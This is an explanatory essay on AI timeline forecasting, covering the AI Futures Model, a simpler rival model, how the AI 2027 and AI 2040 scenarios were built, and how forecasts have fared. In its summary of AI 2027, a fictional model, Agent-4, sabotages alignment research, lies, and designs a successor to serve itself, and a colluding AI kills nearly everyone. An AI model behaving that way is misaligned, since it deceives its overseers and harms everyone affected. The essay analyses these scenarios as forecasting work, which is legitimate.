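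### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, runs many simulations, each with input values drawn from the authors' ranges. At every step, a simulation combines the work of the company's programmers and its AI into total coding labor. That labor and the chips available for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The resulting research makes software more efficient, though by less and less as ideas get harder to find. More efficient software and new training chips raise effective compute, which makes the AI better at coding and at choosing experiments. This increases the amount of research in the next step.

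The first stage of the AI Futures Model ends with the Automated Coder, a system that could replace all of a company's programmers. The authors guess what time horizon such a system would need, then use METR's trend to calculate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. METR's own projection depends only on the date, so it would not change if companies stopped buying chips. In the AI Futures Model, slower chip purchases delay the milestone and help from AI brings it closer.

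The required horizon is the weakest input. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The difference is about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years at one doubling every four months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered the requirement from three years to one, based on his judgment of how impressive one model, Opus 4.6, seemed. He also cut the current doubling time, which came from measurements, from 5.5 months to 4. Together with new data, these changes brought his median for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year.

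In the second stage, AI writes all the code and people still direct the research. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. How long it takes depends on how much automated coding helps when chips are scarce, how good the AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. The authors lacked direct measurements of AI's research taste, so they looked at how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability on other skills and assumed taste would follow a similar path.

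The third stage is the intelligence explosion, which passes through superintelligence and ends at the limits of intelligence. The model defines a superintelligence as an AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The fastest explosions usually need a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste makes each doubling of AI's research speedup come sooner than the last, with no extra chips or coding.

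With median inputs, the model doesn't produce a taste-only singularity, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only taste improves. In the 2025 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. Because chip supplies also grow in the model, a company can still reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity, but it usually takes longer. With Lifland's inputs, the gap between the Automated Coder and superintelligence was less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%.

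The published forecasts combine the model's output with the forecasters' judgment. Lifland raised those two chances to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. He also moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes. Kokotajlo felt the milestone could not be more than five years away but mostly deferred to the model. These adjustments make it hard to tell afterward whether a good forecast came from the equations or from the forecasters' judgment.

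### Adding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the project reduced its reliance on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute reaching the milestone requires.

The forecasters' favorite method extrapolates coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

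This finish line is easier to defend than a time horizon, which is a poorly defined target. Mistakes about the required uplift also matter less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, delays the forecast by less than four months. The forecast depends more on the current uplift, which is poorly measured, and on its growth rate. If uplift were already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the same calculation would give September 2027. Those surveys also implied much faster growth than Kokotajlo assumed. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Part of this rise reflected an unusually large jump in ability with Mythos Preview, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because other researchers he respects expected slower growth.

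The full model uses uplift slightly differently. The authors enter today's uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates how capable AI has to be before a company would choose it over all of its human programmers. Uplift grows faster as the milestone approaches and fewer tasks are left for people.

The other method uses the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect from a company that had just built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers, so the authors use their judgment to adjust for such factors.

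Each forecaster combines the three methods using their own weights, with uplift weighted most heavily. Kokotajlo was struck that all three "independently" gave him nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs for all of them, and they share the rest of the model. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams.

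The August version also includes the time it takes to train a new model before a company can benefit from better algorithms. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### A model with eight inputs

By METR's count, the original AI Futures Model had 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, has eight. Its author, Thomas Kwa, wrote it in about 15 hours and made no use of time horizons. The model has three equations:

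growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f = σ(v × log(C × S / E))

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is the number of human researchers and R is the amount of research they produce. f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them, and v sets how quickly f rises from there. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each person gets 1 / (1 − f) times as much done. Better software and more compute raise f, which raises R and improves software faster.

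Kwa estimated that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that software was improving fivefold a year. Because v is very uncertain, Kwa assumed that raising f from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research around 2032. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output.

Most of Kwa's simplifications were meant to delay this result. In his model, AI never automates quite all of the research, the tasks left to people slow down the rest, and ability cannot grow faster than exponentially unless its inputs do. However, he sets the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute to 1, which makes the result arrive earlier than it would with the AI Futures Model's central value, which corresponds to about 0.87. The difference has little effect on his dates, because the ratio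 of labor to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period.

Kwa objects mainly that the larger model is far too sensitive to the shape of the horizon trend. Changing a single parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which plays the role of d in the earlier formula, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can measure this parameter precisely enough, because time horizon itself is too loosely defined. Nguyen and Fithian's results support this doubt, since doublings can appear to speed up over a stretch of the scale where difficulty barely rises, when only the scale has changed. The project's own results are also sensitive to the trend's shape. In December 2025, switching from the accelerating curve to an exponential one delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, with Kokotajlo's inputs. The August version reduced the problem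 by giving uplift the most weight.

The dates in Kwa's model vary less. They depend mainly on β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and on v, the speed of automation. Even a β of 0.9, near the top of the range, gives a median of 2034. Dates after 2036 require both a high β and slow automation. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

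Some of this stability comes from what the simpler model omits. It can't represent an AI with much better research taste than any human, so it doesn't forecast what happens after automation. Forecasting that period requires the AI Futures Model's extra detail, even though the model's inputs are poorly known. So far, however, the detail has mostly added ways to get the date of automation wrong, and the project's largest revision came from correcting its own assumptions and a bug.

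Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which provided an early test of their forecasts. Less than three months before, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure and using those to date later milestones. This is a standard way to update, but the resulting dates depend on a small and unusual subset of simulations from a model that had just been badly wrong. The filtered simulations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027. Straight-line and exponential extrapolations of taste, uplift and automation levels gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

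Kwa's model would not have done better. With software improving fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, software has to improve about 2.1 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with the highest returns to labor in Kwa's range, this requires an eightfold labor uplift, with AI doing about 88% of the research. Going from 50% in January to 88% would take 20 times as much effective compute on the most favorable value of v, but at the model's starting pace, effective compute grows only about ninefold in ten months. The mismatch shrinks if much of the speedup came from extra experiments, as Tadepalli argues. Kwa had wanted to test the model against earlier years but thought this was probably impossible, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

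## How scenario forecasts are written

A forecasting model gives a range of dates for each milestone, but it doesn't describe what companies, governments and voters would be doing by then. Scenario writers describe this by following one possible path. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows one from mid-2025 to 2030, much of it month by month, and gives predictive accuracy as its goal.

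### Writing one period at a time

The team started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, writing the period up to mid-2025, then the one after it, until they reached an ending. They say they then scrapped the draft and started again "many times", and that they weren't aiming for any particular ending. Working forwards makes it harder to pick a dramatic ending and invent a route to it, though by the second draft the writers knew how the first had ended.

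Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean decided what happens in the story. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote it in a livelier style. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project thanks Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's best-known critics, so commenting on a draft evidently didn't mean agreeing with it.

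The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, wargames in which eight to fourteen people spend four hours simulating how the development of very powerful AI might go. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Each game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team chose this moment because it was the last one in the scenario that felt anything like a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The games may help predict how people would react to a superhuman coder, but they aren't evidence that one will exist by 2027, because every game assumes it.

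Five longer forecasts support the story, covering chip supply, when the superhuman coder will arrive, how fast the takeoff will be, what goals AI systems might develop, and how well companies can protect their models from theft. To forecast the takeoff, the team estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened each gap according to how much AI would be speeding up the research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, independently estimated timelines, takeoff and revenue.

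The later parts of the scenario rest on less evidence. Up to the end of 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, the AI in the scenario speeds up its own development, so the team had to guess how far to adjust those trends upwards. By October 2027, they were guessing at the strategies of AI systems more capable than the best humans in most fields. They compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

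The team's first ending, the race ending, was a disaster, so they added a more hopeful one, the slowdown ending, which starts from roughly the same premises. The race ending is what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same branching point. Readers therefore shouldn't take the two as equally likely. The team doesn't recommend either ending, although they think slowing down is the better choice.

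### From Agent-1 to the two endings

The leading American company in the story is a fictional one called OpenBrain. Its American competitors are three to nine months behind, and so is DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival, for most of the story. OpenBrain builds the largest data centers in the world and trains its models to be especially good at AI research. The team gives most of these models an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many weeks the company would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with it:

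| Model | Date in the story | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, then 10 by June |
| OpenBrain's best AI | August 2027 | 25 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50, later 70 |
| Safer-1 (slowdown ending) | October 2027 | 20 |
| DeepCent-1 (slowdown ending) | February 2028 | 150 |
| Safer-3 (slowdown ending) | February 2028 | 200 |

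These multipliers leave out the supply of chips, so they don't measure the overall pace of progress. With chips arriving at the usual rate, a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast. The baseline also changes over time. A multiplier of 100 means a hundred times the speed that people would manage without AI at that point, after the easy discoveries have been made. If people would have reached the limits of an approach after five more years, AI at that multiplier reaches them in 18 days, and progress stops there.

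In the scenario "AI 2027", China brings almost half of its AI computing power under a collective led by DeepCent in 2026. In February 2027, China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. A month later, OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Together they match 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithms improve only four times as fast, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research are bottlenecks. By June, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

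Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and it rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. OpenBrain's safety researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some alignment work (research on making AI pursue the intended goals) when they add random noise to its workings. This suggests that it may have been using its intelligence to sabotage that work. The researchers have several clues like this but no proof. After a whistleblower leaks their memo, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

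In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than OpenBrain's. Agent-5 becomes superintelligent by December 2027. The summary of AI 2027 gives a multiplier of 2,000 for this milestone. The American and Chinese systems persuade their governments to build armies of robots, then arrange a peace treaty under which a single new AI replaces both systems. The treaty is a sham because the new AI serves the two old ones. In mid-2030, the new AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

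In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down instead. Researchers cut the links between copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut it down and build Safer-1, which is weaker but reasons in English that people can read. Meanwhile the President merges the other leading American AI projects into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. An aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, follows in April 2028 and makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart. Humans remain in control, though in practice a committee of technology executives and government officials holds most of the power.

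### Why the likeliest path is still unlikely

A story can be the most likely single path and still have little chance of coming true. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of going as written if all the earlier ones did. The chance that all ten go as written is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If a scenario has ten steps, each with one alternative and a constant 80% chance of being right, the path it describes is more likely than any other single path. A path that differs only at the fourth step, for example, has a chance of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 2.7%. But any of the ten steps could be the one that differs, so the chance that exactly one step is wrong is 27%, and the chance that exactly two are wrong is 30%. A reader who finds every step quite believable should expect about two of them to be wrong.

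The multiplication is correct only if each 80% already takes the earlier steps into account. People more naturally judge each step by itself, and multiplying those figures can give far too low an answer when the steps have a common cause. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of the ten steps has a 95% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 35% chance. Judged by itself, each step still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all ten is now:

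0.75 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.35¹⁰ ≈ 45%

This is four times as high as before. If the steps always happened or failed together, it would be 80%.

Many steps in AI 2027 make other steps more likely. As OpenBrain's models get better at research, China has more reason to steal them and the American government has more reason to get involved. Other steps make later ones less likely. Strong evidence that Agent-4 is dangerous would make the committee more likely to stop, but the race ending requires it to continue. AI 2027 also identifies an important assumption, that OpenBrain's models stop writing out their reasoning in English from Agent-3 onwards. If the first systems to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the team says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

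Any one path to an outcome is also much less likely than the outcome itself. AI could take over without anyone stealing Agent-2 or a committee voting on Agent-4. Multiplying the probabilities of the scenario's steps therefore shows that the scenario won't come true in every detail, but it helps little in estimating how likely an AI takeover is. The team never claimed that every detail would come true.

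### The most likely year and the median year

The year in the title caused a similar confusion. The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here is an invented forecast in which they differ:

| Year | Chance that it happens that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
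| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 10% | 53% |
| 2030 | 7% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. This forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year but gives a 72% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of that year. Forecasts of AI milestones often have this shape, because a milestone can be decades late but only a few years early.

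Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. The team kept the story in 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". The other team members' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four fifths of the possibilities. All of this was public at launch, but the team didn't add a note about modes and medians to the scenario's website until November 2025, "to prevent misunderstandings".

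The story's takeoff begins in the year the team considered most likely, while the pace of progress during 2027 is roughly their median guess. The month-by-month format cannot show how uncertain they were about that pace. They thought progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so what takes a year in the story could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

### One story or several

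Kokotajlo had already written one scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", an August 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. He planned a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI hired him and he could no longer speculate freely in public. After he left in 2024, he founded the AI Futures Project to write it. The 2021 post did much to establish his reputation, because it anticipated sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT. It also forecast a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not happened by 2025. One successful scenario is encouraging, but people are much more likely to remember scenarios that turned out well.

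In his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, added the gains from turning chatbots into agents, and argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027. Readers can reject one of these trends and work out how the conclusion changes, which is hard to do with a forecast written as a story. But the trends can't be used to predict how a president or a rival government would respond, so Aschenbrenner had to rely on his judgment for that.

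Both of them presented mainly one future. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They built them around two questions:

- Does automated research bring rapid progress towards fully autonomous, general AI, or does progress level off and leave narrower tools?
- Does one actor dominate the development of advanced AI, or do several compete?

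Each scenario has two endings, making ten outcomes in total. Özcan and colleagues built the scenarios by consulting experts and using morphological analysis, in which planners list the main uncertainties and the possible values of each, then look for consistent combinations. The Centre for Future Generations groups this work with Shell's energy scenarios and climate scientists' pathways, and treats Kokotajlo's 2021 post as an exception because it follows a single story.

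A set of scenarios helps an official find policies that would work in most of them. But the official can't use it to decide how much to spend on preparing for each scenario unless someone also estimates how likely each one is. AI 2027 instead presents a view of what will probably happen, but it is less useful to anyone who expects something else.

Writers also have to decide what governments do. GO-Science, the British government's science office, combined six major uncertainties into five narratives for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It left out all policy responses so that officials could try out their own. AI 2027 includes the theft, the export controls and the committee's vote in its forecast. Including government actions is more realistic, but it makes the scenario harder to use for testing a policy, because a new policy early in the story could change everything after it.

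### A scenario about what should happen

In July 2026, Larsen, Dean, Kokotajlo and three others published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Like *AI 2027*, it tells a detailed story year by year, but this story recommends a plan, called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team doesn't predict that the two countries will do this. Kokotajlo said on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". The team then forecasts what it thinks would happen if governments adopted the plan.

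According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the scenario is wishful only about America, whose leaders always choose well. Everyone else pursues their own interests and cheats when that benefits them. China accepts the deal partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The two countries control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centers that both can inspect. In the early 2030s they let AI improve up to a shared limit, which they hold at about the level of the best human minds in the middle of the decade. They use these systems to solve alignment and many other problems. Around 2040, when they are confident that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

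Turning the plan into a story showed how its parts constrain one another. The team estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. China could secretly use the other 1.5% to build dangerous AI, which the team calculates would take somewhat more than a decade. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose within about that time, a deadline that someone writing a sensible policy paper about tracking chips could miss. The deadline is one reason the plan keeps AI improving as fast as the team thinks is safe.

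The AI Futures Project uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. If the attempt fails, the policy is probably less promising than it looked, or has side effects that its supporters haven't mentioned. The project thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test. It suggests that few people try it because testing their own proposals might turn up embarrassing problems, and testing a rival's takes a lot of work for little benefit in debate. Larsen (2026) adds in *Plan A* that most proposals are abstract enough to suit many possible futures, so nobody has explored their tradeoffs in any particular one.

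Concrete detail also helps critics. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries about the chips that countries would build under Plan A while holding back the research that could set off an explosion. If the deal collapsed, companies could quickly switch those chips to that research, and the explosion would be much faster than if nobody had made a deal. How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. If an uncontrolled explosion was already 99% likely to cause extinction, speeding it up wouldn't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the plan could raise that risk greatly.

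The team had anticipated this and proposed what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, so China could shut the chips down if it caught the Americans cheating. It is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to this, a difficulty that a vaguer proposal for "verifiable limits" would have hidden. Larsen has since suggested a version that mainly limits the number of chips, which would leave fewer chips to misuse and be easier to enforce.

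### The charge of false precision

The newsletter Faster, Please! applies a harsher test to AI 2040. It argues that readers may reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is, just as jurors may disregard everything a witness says if the witness lied about one material fact. This is fair for the parts of the story that depend on the premise but too harsh for the rest. Even if American leaders would never be as wise as Plan A requires, the estimate of how many chips inspectors could find might still be right. But the government's payment to every citizen in the story, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, depends on the deal, on AI that stays under control, and on growth rates that no economy has ever had.

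Precise figures make scenarios look far more certain than they are. AI 2027 states how many people approve and disapprove of OpenBrain in July 2027, and gives each side's research multiplier a month later. Its team replies that vague claims about the future are frustrating, and concrete ones let people check years later who was right. The team admits that predicting the future in this way is in one sense impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war, but points out that the American military still finds it useful to simulate a war over Taiwan.

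This defense works well for numbers that come from the supporting forecasts, such as each country's share of the world's chips, because readers can look up the reasoning and argue with it. It is much weaker for the approval ratings and the six-to-four vote, which mainly make the story feel real. Each extra detail lowers the chance that the whole story is right, even if it makes the story more convincing. The two kinds of number appear side by side, and readers can't easily tell which ones the team would bet on. Attaching a probability or a range to the most important events would help, and make the scenario easier to score afterwards.

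Rival scenarios would also help show which events depend on one team's guesses, since an event that several teams reach from different assumptions probably doesn't. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative to AI 2027, along with $100 for each error readers found and at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast. Larsen now wants a large set of competing scenarios, including ones about an indefinite halt, international limits on the number of chips, and a single international project to build frontier AI.

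## How the forecasts have fared and changed

AI 2027 gave enough precise figures that people could start checking it within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario's numbers for 2025. They compared how fast each figure had actually moved with the pace in the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

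The individual results varied. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI was also speeding up software research less than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate for early 2025.

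At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected companies' chips and staff to grow more slowly than before, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### How far to trust the score

Forecasters who grade themselves make choices that affect the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over prediction categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose the less flattering method, but its result also fit better with the later dates they had come to expect.

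AI 2027's forecasters also had to decide what counted as their prediction. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind AI 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the forecasters had published, which contained an error. The score for AI's contribution to research is even less reliable, because it compares one of the forecasters' estimates with another.

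In August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. By then they had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change in which predictions were counted.

The forecasters thought their scenario's description of early 2026, when AI automates much of coding, had been very accurate. The description of mid-2026 was less accurate, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects and American developers had weaker security than in the scenario. Their largest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI.

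*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside reader's review, estimated that events were about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. The scenario was then six months old, so events were moving at about 83% of its predicted pace. The reader acknowledged that these early predictions were the easiest to verify. The review and the team's own scores all suggest that AI 2027 was somewhat too fast, but they are too imprecise to show whether a takeoff would come in 2027 or 2028.

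### Most other forecasters were too slow

AI 2027 looks better when compared with other forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own predictions and other people's against 18 months of progress:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
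| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: around 2054 | September 2026 |

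Todd had expected faster progress than most people on both tests, but he still greatly underestimated it. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were generally too optimistic, but only slightly. Their forecasts for the next six months would have been quite accurate as forecasts for the next six to eighteen months.

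Todd attributes many of his mistakes to uncertainty about which trend to extend. AI had improved faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. He also notes that on many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so early scores look less promising than they are.

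Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on the team's own estimate of 70% to 90% for the overall pace. His comparison also includes a lot of mathematics and programming, where AI improved especially fast. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The record is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on AI tests, but a much weaker reason to expect rapid economic change.

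### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic made an even more aggressive forecast than the AI 2027 team. In March 2025, it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" (AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines) in late 2026 or early 2027. It often describes such AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In late 2025, Greenblatt turned this into something people could check, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He inferred from Anthropic's descriptions that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

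- Carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- Do virtually all the remote scientific research at any one company, in most fields.
- Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough chips to do them all at once.

Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. He assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and put his own estimate at 6%.

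Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked backwards to estimate what would have to happen first. He compressed the events of AI 2027 into 60% of the time:

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Current abilities when Greenblatt was writing |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Most tasks that take two weeks |
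| September 2026 | About 5 | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Not given | Everything in Anthropic's description |

Anthropic appears to be ahead of this schedule if its staff were right in October that they were working twelve times as fast, but Greenblatt had doubted their earlier reports. The tasks AI can do also suggest slower progress than the schedule predicts. By September, Greenblatt's schedule has AI completing most engineering tasks that take many months, whereas OpenAI's research intern from that month could do some tasks that take a researcher a few days.

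Greenblatt underestimated the pace of AI progress in some respects. He extended METR's trend to predict an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview reached it by May. He had also expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, he reports in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is only a half or a third as long as on METR's tasks.

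This large difference between kinds of task helps explain why Anthropic's forecast is still hard to score. AI can finish very large programming projects when a computer can check the result, but it can still need help with much shorter jobs inside the company that built it. Greenblatt's test depends on both kinds of work. Even so, he took the evidence as a reason to expect faster progress in 2026.

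### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly since publishing AI 2027, often for different milestones. In April 2025, its *Timelines Forecast* estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive, while later updates gave dates for the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher. The team also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is what the team usually means by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

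The table keeps the milestones separate. It draws on the team's updates and on AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the dates are medians unless it says otherwise:

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Forecast | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | Lifland: 2030 | The team's first model gave earlier dates, but Lifland allowed for mistakes in it |
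| Automated Coder | December 2025 | Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: mid-2032 | A new model that corrected how AI speeds up research |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| TED-AI | April 2025 | Kokotajlo: 2028. Lifland: 2031 | Estimates of how far benchmark scores were from real work, and results from the first model |
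| TED-AI | July and August 2025 | Lifland: 2033. Kokotajlo: end of 2029 | Lifland corrected the model and took account of METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo largely agreed with Greenblatt's view after a discussion |
| TED-AI | November 2025 | Kokotajlo: about 2030. Lifland: 2035 | Progress was slower than in AI 2027, and the new model's early results pointed to later dates |
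| TED-AI | January 2026 | Kokotajlo: December 2030. Lifland: January 2035 | The finished model, adjusted for factors it left out |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | Both: about a year and a half earlier | The evidence that moved the Automated Coder |
| TED-AI | November 2026 | All forecasters: a 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | Kokotajlo: a 50% chance before 2029 | The model with the new methods |
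| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | All forecasters: probably in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

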